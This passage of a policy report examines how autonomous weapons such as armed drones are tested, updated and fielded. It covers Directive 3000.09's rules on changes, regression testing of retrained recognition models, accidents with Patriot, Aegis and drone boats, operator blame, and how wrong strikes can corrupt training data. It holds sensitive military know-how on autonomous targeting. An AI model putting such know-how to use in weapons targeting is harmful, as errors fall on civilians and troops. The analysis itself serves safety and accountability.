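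*Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal method for combining a small number of real measurements with a large number of machine predictions. The method uses the measurements to correct the predictions, and its margin of error is valid even if the predictions are poor, though better predictions make it narrower. It works best for quantities such as average miss distance. For rare wrong attacks, the small live sample still limits what the team can conclude, and simulation is useful mainly for finding situations to test in live flights.

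The record of earlier software versions is also evidence, but it is easy to overrate. *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that even an assessor who is certain the new version is better can be too optimistic if they start from the old version's record.

Suppose the old version was equally likely to be faultless or to fail once in ten attacks, and the engineers have since cut that failure rate to once in 1,000. The new version is no worse than the old one, and it completes 100 attacks without a failure. An assessor who still assumed that a faulty version fails once in ten attacks would be almost sure that the new one was faultless, because a drone that fails that often would hardly ever complete 100 attacks without a failure. But a drone that fails once in 1,000 attacks usually would,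 so the chance that the new version is faultless is still close to even.

### Checking that an update broke nothing

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. For ordinary software, this takes little effort and the results are clear. A retrained model is harder to check because it can improve on average and still get worse in places. Suppose the old model misjudged 60 of 10,000 pictures held back from training, and the new one misjudges 45, having corrected 35 of the old errors and added 20. If 12 of the 20 new errors are fire engines mistaken for armoured vehicles, most reviewers would keep the old model.

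The tester should therefore compare the two versions picture by picture and set a separate limit for each kind of civilian object. The operational test manual also warns that training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models. Each new model needs its own test results, even if its training recipe has already been approved.

An update keeps nearly all of the old test evidence if engineers leave the old model alone and add a check that can only veto its attacks. The new version can't attack anything that the old one would have spared, so the limit that earlier tests put on wrong attacks still holds. This is true only if the drone ends its mission after a veto. If it flies on, it may attack a bus that the old version would never have reached.

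### What the directive requires after a change

Directive 3000.09 requires testing of any change made to a weapon after initial operational testing, to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Initial operational testing is the first full trial by military testers under realistic conditions. Testers must use automated tools, including simulation, wherever feasible. The rules cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

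The tests must also identify any new operating states. An operating state is what the system is doing at a given moment, such as searching, tracking or diving. If an update lets a drone circle and wait after losing its target, this waiting is a new state, and the operational test office can require separate tests of it. If an update changes which state can follow which, for example by letting the drone go from searching to diving without tracking first, the office may require a new operational test of the whole system.

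These rules suit conventional software better than learned models. Retraining a model can change which objects make the drone switch from searching to diving, without changing any state or transition. Only the general duty to protect safety features covers such a change, and the directive doesn't define a safety feature. The recognition model should count as one in a weapon that picks its own targets.

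The directive's specific rules on changes take initial operational testing as their starting point, but a fast programme may reach that testing late, and a prototype may never reach it. Without it, the directive's general requirement for rigorous and realistic testing still applies. Several of the rules on changes also depend on instructions from an operational test office that has lost much of its staff.

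A weapon can need new tests even if its code hasn't changed. The service that owns it must arrange monitoring to detect changes in its design or operating environment that call for more testing. If an enemy starts using a new kind of decoy, for example, the old test results may no longer apply.

After a modification, a weapon that needed senior approval has to pass both gates again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that it no longer fits what the officials approved. Wood and Hamilton think time pressure is greatest in the review of these changes. This rule gives programmes a good reason to ask for a clearly described scope from the start, because an approval for "armoured vehicles in open country" settles many later arguments that an approval for "the system" leaves open.

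The directive also favours speed. Tests of AI-enabled weapons must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data, and the officials at the second gate must see proof that they can do so fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon that takes a year to correct would fail this requirement even if its first version were excellent. So a developer with a quick release process has an advantage, if that process includes the tests.

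The two demands conflict when troops discover a fault during an operation. The quickest safe response is often to return to an earlier version, which already has test results, and the operational test manual calls for testers to support the ability to switch back. If the earlier version has the same fault, commanders can shrink the search area, disable one type of target or go back to having an operator choose each target. These measures allow time to test a proper correction.

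### Three updates in one release

Suppose a company has three updates ready for an armed drone that hunts tanks by itself and has already passed both senior reviews. The first improves battery management, the second replaces the recognition model with one retrained on recent pictures, and the third adds mobile radars to the list of targets.

| Update | Tests to repeat | Legal review | Senior review |
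|---|---|---|---|
| Battery management | Laboratory rig, flight time, termination system, a few range flights | No, unless the drone can now exceed its approved time or area | No, on the same condition |
| Retrained model | Fresh held-back pictures, comparison with the old model, decoys, a new count of clean flights | Yes, if errors on civilian objects rise or the approval's conditions no longer hold | Only if the model differs enough to fall outside the approval |
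| Mobile radars as targets | A full set of trials for radars and for everything that resembles them | Yes | Yes, before formal development and before fielding |

A battery update is usually harmless. But if it extends a drone's flight from 30 minutes to 45, the drone can search ground that the commander never examined, and if it cuts power to save energy, the termination receiver might not get enough. The engineers should keep the old time limit in the software and trigger the termination system a few times to check that it still works. They can then release the update within days.

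After retraining the model, the team has to decide which earlier flights still count. Flights that tested navigation or the fuze do, because the model doesn't affect those parts, but flights that tested target choice don't. The team would test the new model on the held-back pictures first, then in simulation, and then in flight on the cases where the old and new models disagree, since those flights are the informative ones. If the programme needs to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for this version alone, it still needs about 3,000 clean trials, so it may have to release new models every few months rather than every fortnight.

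Adding radars changes the target set, which is one of the directive's triggers. A radar truck can resemble a television van or a mobile phone mast on a trailer, so the tank trials are a poor guide to the mistakes the drone is likely to make with radars. Having an operator select each radar wouldn't exempt the drone from the senior review, because it would still select and attack tanks by itself, and the directive's exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode. A separate version that could attack only targets an operator had selected would be exempt, though it would still need the legal review.

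It is better to release the three updates separately, even though one test campaign looks cheaper than three. In a combined release, either the battery update waits months for the radar approval, or the radar code goes out switched off and only a setting keeps the drone within its approval. If the combined version malfunctions, engineers also have three possible causes to investigate. It is also better to keep critical and non-critical code apart, which the guidebook recommends and calls code isolation. Without that separation, a battery update could affect the recognition model by using up the same memory, and the company would have to repeat nearly all its tests after every update.

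### Agreeing the limits in advance

Medical regulators have faced the same problem with AI that reads scans. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker lists the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and check each one, and the risks. Under the plan, it can then make those changes without a new application. A company might get permission to retrain its model on images from new brands of scanner, as long as the model still passes the agreed tests. Changing the device's purpose would generally need a new application.

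A similar plan would fit the Pentagon's rules without any change to the directive, because senior officials already decide the scope of what they approve. The operational test manual also requires programmes to decide which events will trigger new operational tests after fielding. For the tank-hunting drone, a plan could contain these terms:

- Engineers may retrain the model on new pictures, but may not add targets, regions or ways of attacking.
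- Government testers hold the test pictures and run the final check.
- Each version must stay within a maximum error rate for every kind of civilian object.
- Testers compare each version with the one that officials originally approved, as well as with the last release.
- The plan expires after a set number of updates or a set time, and lapses at once after an unexplained wrong attack.

Comparing each release with the original version keeps small declines from compounding. If each release could instead be 10 per cent worse than the one before, ten releases could make the drone 2.6 times as likely to attack the wrong thing without any of them breaking the rule. The limit on the number of updates also limits the chance that, after repeated attempts, an unsafe version passes by luck.

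The medical comparison has limits. Medical scanners don't face an enemy trying to fool them, as weapons do. Doctors often find out later whether a patient had cancer, but a drone that explodes can't send back a record of what it hit, so engineers may never learn of errors in the field. The Pentagon would also be judging weapons it buys, whereas the FDA doesn't buy the devices it regulates. These differences are reasons to use testers from outside the programme and to require narrower plans that expire sooner than those the FDA might accept. They don't justify reviewing every update from the beginning, which would soon overwhelm the reviewers and get them into the habit of approving updates without proper scrutiny.

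### Whether the new software rules reach weapons

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect in September 2026, pushes the whole department towards frequent software releases. It covers all software throughout its life, including firmware, and its procedures extend to embedded systems, meaning software built into equipment. It applies to weapon systems because it contains no exemption for them.

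The instruction's main exception is for software funded from the budgets for research, technology development and prototypes, and it ends when that software moves into acquisition or operational use. A prototype drone can therefore stay outside the instruction for most of its fail-fast phase.

The instruction directs teams to treat testing "as continuous activities, not final gates" and to automate it as much as possible. Operational testers must plan early, watch development and accept automated results as evidence, but only if those results have "sufficient operational fidelity". That condition will matter a great deal for autonomous weapons because automated tests run mostly in simulation. For operational tests of software, the instruction also refers to the Department of Defense manual *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024).

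Several requirements would help a reviewer of autonomous weapons. Programmes must set measurable benchmarks for each AI capability, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. They must record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. A person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers remain accountable for code that AI writes. These rules seem to have been written for coding assistants, and it is unclear whether a retrained recognition model counts as an AI-generated change. If it does, approval would have to rest on test results, because a person would learn nothing from reading the model's millions of parameters.

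The instruction doesn't mention Directive 3000.09 and ranks below it, so it creates no shortcut around the senior review or the directive's rules on changes. But a software manager who follows only the instruction could set up a fast release process that omits the checks for new operating states and for changes that need senior approval. The White House ordered an update to the directive in June, and the drafters could close this gap by making those checks a required step in every weapon's release process.

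The software acquisition pathway, the preferred route for buying software, is open to weapons too, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*. Guidance from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSW(R&E) (2026), calls for a usable product within a year of the first funding and updates at least once a year after that. A yearly release leaves time for 3,000 clean flights, but a weekly one doesn't. The pressure to release weapons software every week comes from the battlefield and from orders such as the July 2025 drone memo, rather than from the pathway.

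Developers of prototypes would do well to keep the records that the instruction requires from the start, even while they are exempt. If a unit takes a prototype into combat, the exemption ends because the software is in operational use. Without those records, nobody can then reconstruct which pictures were used to train each version or how many test runs it failed.

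## When early versions go to troops: the risk to operators and friendly forces

When an army issues a weapon, soldiers find the faults that testers missed, often with other soldiers close by. Frequent releases make this more common because each version can introduce new faults and has flown little before it is issued. If testers miss a drone fault that appears once in 100 flights, a brigade that makes 2,000 flights in a month would encounter it about 20 times.

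An early version of a weapon may fail when soldiers need it. A platoon that counts on a drone to destroy a machine gun can end up worse off than one that planned without a drone. The weapon may also attack friendly forces. This danger is greatest in air defence, where crews have very little time to decide and friendly aircraft share the sky with the enemy's.

An early version of a weapon may also injure its own crew. An Israeli drone killed two soldiers in an accident, and drones of that type had already failed to detonate at least seven times, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures*, which relays a report by the Israeli news outlet N12. In three incidents in 2025, drones of the same type had exploded while soldiers were examining them. This history was a reason to ground the drones earlier, though it doesn't show what the two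 soldiers knew.

Some warning signs appear before the first serious accident. Maintainers or earlier users know of a fault, but new crews learn of it only by running into it. The weapon arrives before the training course, or the course teaches a version that engineers have since replaced. Crews invent workarounds, such as switching off an alarm that sounds too often. Each may be sensible by itself, but it can remove a safeguard the designers relied on.

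### Accidents with older military software

All of these signs appear in accidents from before weapons used machine learning. In *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traced several of those accidents to how the Pentagon bought the software.

Scholars usually explain such accidents in one of two ways. According to "normal accidents" theory, some accidents are unavoidable in very complex systems where one event quickly triggers the next. Scholars of "high reliability organisations" reply that experienced crews with a strong safety culture can keep dangerous technology safe. Ding thinks both groups start too late, because they look mainly at what happens after a system enters service.

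Ding first describes the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it near the end. By then, a confusing display is expensive to change. Developers may have overlooked ways troops will use the system, and known faults may stay because the design is too far along to fix them. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage.

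Ding tested this idea by process tracing, which means reconstructing the decisions behind an outcome and checking which theory best predicts them. The study covers one success and three accidents that other scholars treat as standard examples of the rival theories. Ding used declassified records, archived discussions among computing specialists, and interviews with contractors and officers. Official inquiries weren't enough, because military operators usually conduct them and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

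The accidents closest to today's problem involved the Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery, causing no casualties. About a week later, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. These three incidents were a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

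The Army already knew that the Patriot was poor at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The problem had appeared in training exercises, and pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Operational testers had also found that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, but nobody corrected this or added it to the operators' training. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

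A Defense Science Board panel was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. Ding attributes this to the main contractor, Raytheon, which left most evaluation by users until the design was nearly complete. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who spent decades on the Patriot, recalled an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. Hawley said the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding accepts that one cause of the F/A-18C shootdown, false missile tracks produced by Patriot radars working close together, was hard to foresee.

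In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings from different moments, if necessary on scratch paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued in the 1970s for adding this information to the display and lost. By Jaffe's account, the Navy discussed the software requirements with the contractor in one meeting of a few hours.

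In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship had touch-screen steering, which sailors regularly disabled to avoid moving the rudder by accident. Its captain habitually ran the system in backup mode, partly because some of the automated functions were hard to understand. That mode removed safeguards and let several stations take control of the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled what. The developers had not consulted the Navy's human-factors specialists. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

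Ding's example of success is the software used to plan the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, the Air Force's software unit, had developed it in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team fixed it within 12 hours, while liaison officers passed on what planners needed.

This is good evidence that operators should have a say while a design can still change, but much weaker evidence for issuing unfinished weapons. The Patriot case is evidence against issuing them, since testers and crews had found the faults and the Army took the system to war with those faults still in it. An engineer can show soldiers a mock-up in the second month of a project, watch them misread a display and redraw it, without putting anyone in danger.

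Ding's four cases also can't show how often each software development method leads to accidents. All are American, each accident had several causes, and none involved an iteratively developed weapon. Ding adds that Kessel Run has been proven in only one mission, where a mistake might have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it. A mistake in a weapon's targeting software is harder to undo. Ding is also sceptical of the Pentagon's enthusiasm for fast development, which officials often justify by its efficiency but seldom by its safety.

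Faults can accumulate in mature systems too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One was destroyed after its crew ejected, and the other was narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes weeks of trouble with the ship's data link and the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, and says the strike group left these problems largely unaddressed. Some of the joint training had been rushed, and one official complained that the ships never had time to say that something didn't work and try something else. The sailors on watch didn't clearly know which identification functions were working, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

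### Drone boats, from the harbour to the Gulf

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing one of the Navy's uncrewed boats out of a harbour in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" but didn't explain whether a person or a malfunction had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The team held a safety stand-down and said it was adding procedures. A physical switch that cut the engine during towing would probably have prevented the accident, regardless of what sent the command.

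A few weeks later, in another test off California, two drone boats collided, one made by BlackSea and the other by its rival Saronic. One had stalled, and the other ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters reported the collision in August 2025 and quoted a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error. One problem was poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. According to two other sources, the Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, and the Pentagon described its tests as "competitive and iterative".

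By March 2026 the Navy was using BlackSea's boat on patrols during the war with Iran. *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) cites a source who said that one of these boats had broken down in the weeks before, in another failed test in the Middle East. A spokesperson for Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, wouldn't discuss the setbacks but said the boats had logged over 450 hours and more than 2,200 nautical miles. Those figures imply an average speed of about five knots, so they give little evidence of how the boats behave at the speeds involved in the 2025 collision.

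Saronic's boat, the Corsair, has the stronger record. In June 2026, one recovered the two crew members of an Army helicopter that came down near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Small Wars Journal's *Meet the Drone Boat That Just Made Military History* (2026). In July, three Corsairs carrying explosives struck a maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base, the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Both missions came a year after the collision off California, which involved the same model. If the Navy had waited for a finished fleet, the Corsair would not have been there to pick up the crew. But a few successes don't establish a failure rate, and the Navy hasn't published one.

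### Anduril's drones in tests and in Ukraine

Anduril's record is similarly mixed. In November 2025 an Altius drone released from an aircraft over a base in Florida dived 8,000 feet to the ground, and another spiralled down in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported both crashes from an Air Force summary. Anduril's spokesperson called them isolated examples. The Air Force confirmed only that the demonstration had taken place.

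Madeline Hart, who is writing a book with Palantir's chief technology officer, defends such crashes in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, arguing that an explosion is better on the test range than on the battlefield. That is a fair defence of the crashes in Florida, but it doesn't cover the failures soldiers encountered after Anduril delivered its drones.

Early in the war in Ukraine, Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones. Four people told Reuters that the drones coped badly with Russian jamming and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. One source said the company had misjudged how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could ruin a flight plan. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at that time and that an improved model, the Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023 with the faults corrected. In January 2025 a Ghost X spun out of control and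 crashed near soldiers during an American exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. An Army spokesperson said the drone had performed strongly in several climates but needed better power management in extreme cold.

Chomsky summarises the company's more detailed reply in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company says 13 Army units flew the Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours in a year, and that one brigade using it did far better against an opposing force than units without it. It also says a software fault made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. Staff noticed this during checks at a separate site, paused the demonstration and flew the drone successfully two days later. Here the fast method worked as its defenders say it should, because staff caught the fault before it could hurt a launch crew.

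Later results for Altius look better. In 2026 the drones hit every target in Taiwan's live-fire tests against targets at sea, according to the OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an automatically written summary of press reports. But the summary does not give the number of shots, and even ten hits in a row would be compatible with a drone that misses one time in four.

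### Why waiting can cost more lives

Suppose ten attack drones a month fly at an outpost. Its guns stop six, and each drone that gets through kills or wounds one soldier on average. A rough prototype interceptor would stop eight. If the army waits six months for the finished version, it avoids the prototype's faults but accepts 12 more casualties from drone attacks.

Now suppose the prototype injures one of its own crew in every 100 launches. Over 60 launches in those six months, that comes to less than one casualty. The army may have little idea of the true rate, because the prototype has made only 30 test launches, all without injury. But even at the upper limit those launches support, just under 10 per cent, the crew would suffer about six casualties, half as many as the delay would cause. Hegseth's order to record delays to counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" rests on this kind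 of reasoning, which is correct in a case like this.

Slower releases can also endanger troops, because corrections may come too late. In 1991 an Iraqi missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to track it. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Ding notes that engineers had already written a correction but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

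Some faults also appear only against a real enemy. Auditors found that Aegis crews could often guess the direction and timing of the threats in their tests, and no American range reproduces everything that Russian jammers do. So a longer test programme may find few of the faults that matter most, while the enemy adapts.

If nobody is attacking the outpost, the same calculation comes out against fielding the weapon early. The unit still risks hurting its crew when it fires its 60 interceptors in training, but it protects no one. Peacetime troops can learn useful things from an unfinished weapon, but they could learn most of them in a supervised trial.

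### What makes the loop in Ukraine work

In Ukraine, a crew that loses several drones to jamming in the morning can send video and flight data to the maker the same day. The maker changes a radio frequency or a piece of software, and a corrected batch can reach the crew within days. By November 2024, Ukraine's government was saying that 96 per cent of the million drones it had sent to the front that year were made in Ukraine. Foreign firms have had to work more closely with the units using their drones. Anduril says it has kept engineers near Ukrainian units almost continuously, at its own expense, and used what they learned to redesign its Ghost drone.

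The short distance between developers and crews matters because the person who rewrites the software can talk to the person who lost the drone. Many Ukrainian units have their own workshops, and crews message makers directly. In the United States, a complaint may pass through a unit's supply staff, a programme office and a contract manager before it reaches an engineer. Some units are trying to shorten this route. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *3D-printed bomb could give US Army squads precision strikes beyond 3 miles* that the Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment built, armed and flew its own explosive drone in Germany in 2026 without contractors. The soldiers put 250 grams of C-4 explosive in a 3D-printed device. They could learn from a failure within the hour, but they also took on the safety problems of making munitions.

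Ukraine's urgency is harder to copy. Ukrainian crews and makers work through the night because they could otherwise lose the war, and they accept drones that an army at peace would send back. An army at peace also has no enemy jamming its drones every day, and aviation and communications rules limit how much it can jam them itself. Its engineers therefore get feedback more slowly and from less demanding conditions. Soldiers who have learned a system's quirks may also move to another post before the next version arrives.

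The drones are also replaceable. A crew that loses a cheap reconnaissance drone launches another and loses little except time. The Pentagon's plan to buy small drones in bulk would give American units the same ability to replace losses. Units can't treat a boat that costs a few million dollars as replaceable, let alone an interceptor battery that shares its airspace with friendly aircraft.

Even in Ukraine, quick feedback mainly corrects frequent and visible faults. A unit that flew 30 drones a day and received a new version each week would get about 210 flights with each version, so a fault that occurs in fewer than one in 70 flights could easily stay hidden until the next version arrived. Jamming and flat batteries would show up at once, but a tendency to dive on a friendly vehicle with an unusual antenna might not. Ukraine's experience therefore supports quick changes to radios and batteries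 more than quick changes to the software that chooses targets.

### When the operator takes the blame

After an accident, the human operator often takes the blame even though they had little control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447.

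Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain of the Vincennes in the 153-page official report and none to RCA, which had built the system. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but nobody responsible for developing the software faced similar consequences. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *Офицер одной из стран НАТО потеряла несколько пальцев* (2026) that a Romanian naval officer lost two fingers while testing a V-BAT drone made by the American company Shield AI, which blamed a breach of safety rules. That may be true, but safety engineers would still ask whether a guard or an automatic cut-off could have prevented the injury.

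Operators do sometimes deserve blame. Investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense (2025), and the Navy relieved the captain of command. The investigators also found fault throughout the chain of command, and the fleet commander admitted failing to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group. The investigators found that some of the targeted aircrew had shared their accounts partly because they saw no correction and little accountability.

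Fail-fast development widens the moral crumple zone, in which operators take the blame for failures they had little control over. An operator who learned last week's version may misjudge this week's, and an investigator may not be able to tell which version was running. With semi-autonomous weapons, a person formally selects every target. If the software puts a box marked "tank" around a friendly vehicle and gives a tired soldier two seconds to confirm it, the record will show that the soldier chose the target. Unfair blame also damages the development method, because soldiers who expect punishment report fewer faults and engineers have fewer failures to learn from.

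### When issuing an unfinished weapon is defensible

An army can justify issuing an unfinished weapon if the weapon counters a current threat better than existing weapons do, and if the unit gets honest information and some control over the risk.

The developer should list each version's known faults in words that a tired corporal can follow. A crew can act on "Drifts up to 300 metres when satellite signals fail; do not launch within 500 metres of friendly troops", but not on "Navigation may degrade in contested environments". Neighbouring units need the list too, because they share the danger without having agreed to use the weapon. An open warning and a safe route would have served the pilots who flew near Patriots in 2003 better than rumours.

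Training has to cover the version the unit will use, including its failures. Crews should see the drone lose its link, pick a wrong target and ignore a command, first in a simulator and then on a range. If engineers change how the weapon chooses targets or how an operator stops it, they should hold the new version back until the crews have practised with it. Minor corrections can still go out weekly.

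The commander must also be able to refuse the weapon, or a new version of it, without the refusal counting against the unit. The unit has to keep its old equipment for refusal to be a real option. Once the weapon is in use, the operator needs an independent way to stop it, like the one range staff have in tests. If the drone attacks out of radio contact, friendly troops must stay outside the area it can reach.

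The reporting channel should run straight from the crew to an engineer who has to reply, with copies to independent testers and to every other unit that has the weapon. Crews should be able to report their own mistakes without punishment, except for recklessness or deliberate misuse. Someone outside the sales and delivery chain also needs the authority to suspend use of the weapon everywhere the same day. Training exercises, test reports and pilots' complaints had already revealed many of the Patriot's faults, so a channel like this would have helped only if the person receiving those warnings could have kept the batteries from firing automatically.

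## When early versions go into combat: the risk to civilians

Soldiers who receive an unfinished drone have usually had some training on it and can report faults. Civilians living where the soldiers use it haven't agreed to its use, don't know which software version is flying overhead, and can't refuse it or ask an engineer to change it. If the drone kills them, its log may be the only record of what happened.

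Fail-fast development depends on engineers noticing each failure. They soon hear about a drone that crashes or loses its link, because the crew complains. But when a drone destroys a farmer's truck instead of a military one, the crew sees a truck explode as expected and may count the worst kind of error as a success.

Many tests also leave out civilians, partly because range staff clear people away to keep them safe. Military exercises have the same weakness. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that advises the armed forces on reducing harm to civilians, found a "ubiquitous gap" in how realistically exercises represent civilian surroundings, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026).

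Testing with too few civilian vehicles can make a dangerous weapon look good. A drone might attack 95 of every 100 military trucks it sees and mistake one civilian truck in 200 for a military one. On a range with 100 trucks of each kind, it would make about 95 correct attacks and probably no wrong ones. In a valley with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, it would make nine or ten correct attacks and about five wrong ones, so about a third of its attacks would hit civilian trucks.

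### How a wrong strike becomes training data

One of those five trucks belongs to a farmer and has a canvas cover, like most of the army trucks in the drone's training pictures. The recognition model rates it as very likely military, and the drone dives. Its video ends on impact. A second drone films the wreck, and the crew reports one truck destroyed.

That evening the unit uploads its logs so that engineers can retrain the model overnight, as Hegseth's July 2025 memo envisages. The picture of the farmer's truck is labelled "military truck" because the drone attacked it as one and the crew confirmed the hit, though they did not confirm whose truck it was.

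If the unit destroyed 100 trucks that month and ten were civilian, its log shows 100 successes. The engineers use 80 of the pictures for training and hold back 20 to test the next model. Two of those 20 show civilian trucks wrongly labelled as military. A model that identifies every truck correctly would score 90 per cent on this test, while one that repeats the mistake would score 100 per cent, so an engineer acting in good faith would choose the worse model. A separate test set held by the government would reveal the problem, but only if its pictures don't come from the same strike logs.

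A 2019 strike in Syria shows how an error of this kind could go uncorrected. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes it using Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people and vehicles in drone video and other images. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

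A person ordered that attack, so Maven detected the target but did not engage it autonomously. But as long as the military rejects the claim, its engineers have no official reason to treat the detection as a mistake.

### Checking what the weapon hit

Somebody outside the unit and the company can break this chain by finding out what the target was before its picture enters a training or test set. Armed forces already assess damage after strikes, but they often focus on whether they destroyed the target. An independent assessor would also investigate what the target was, using evidence that the drone's software did not produce, such as earlier images from another aircraft, hospital records or interviews with relatives. Until the assessor answers, engineers should label the picture "unknown" and leave it out of both sets.

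A unit that launches 2,000 drones a month can't investigate every strike, but assessors could examine a random sample. If they found no civilian targets in 60 strikes, the error rate would probably be below 5 per cent. Units shouldn't choose the sample, because they would tend to pick strikes with clear video, which are the least likely to involve an unnoticed mistake.

A large war makes this harder. A study that the Civilian Protection Center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that such a war may require estimating harm across wide areas instead of incident by incident. Those estimates would help a commander decide whether a campaign was doing too much harm. Engineers would still need the sample of individual strikes, because they can't trace a total for a whole city back to one mislabelled picture.

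Assessments also have to arrive in time to inform later versions. In February 2024 American strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student identified by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Central Command said at the time that Maven had helped identify targets. The military first admitted probable civilian deaths in late 2024 and confirmed one man's death in July 2025, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Maven may have had no part in the error, since al-Rawi could have been near a correctly identified target. But a company that released a new model every two weeks would have issued more than 30 versions before that confirmation.

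### What the law requires of an attacker

Three duties in the law of war protect civilians during an attack. Distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

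A civilian death does not by itself prove a violation of the law of war. The proportionality rule allows some incidental harm, and commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, which sets out these duties in most detail, but it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

The treaty doesn't require a weapon to pass particular tests before an attack, but there is a good argument that relying on an untested weapon can breach the duty of precaution. When a drone picks its own targets, its recognition software does part of the verification. A commander who has seen no test results for that software in conditions similar to those where the drone will fly has little reason to believe that the verification works, and can't judge whether the drone would harm fewer civilians than another available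 weapon. If a tested version was available, or an operator could have confirmed each target with little military disadvantage, the commander has arguably skipped a feasible precaution.

There are serious objections. Armies have always had to use new weapons against an enemy for the first time. A commander at the front can't run a test programme and may reasonably trust the officials who approved the weapon. Urgency also affects what is feasible, so a unit about to be overrun may use an interceptor that nobody has finished testing.

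These objections weigh less when the commander had a choice. The argument for a breach is strongest if a unit uses last night's model over a town while the previous, tested model is still available, and weak if it launches the new model over empty desert. Commanders also rely less on the untested part when the area and time of an attack are tightly limited, or when an operator chooses the target. An early version may then be lawful to use even though its target recognition is still poor.

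### Whether a better weapon would spare civilians

People also attack the wrong targets. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner that their own system had tracked correctly. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls authorising fire as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

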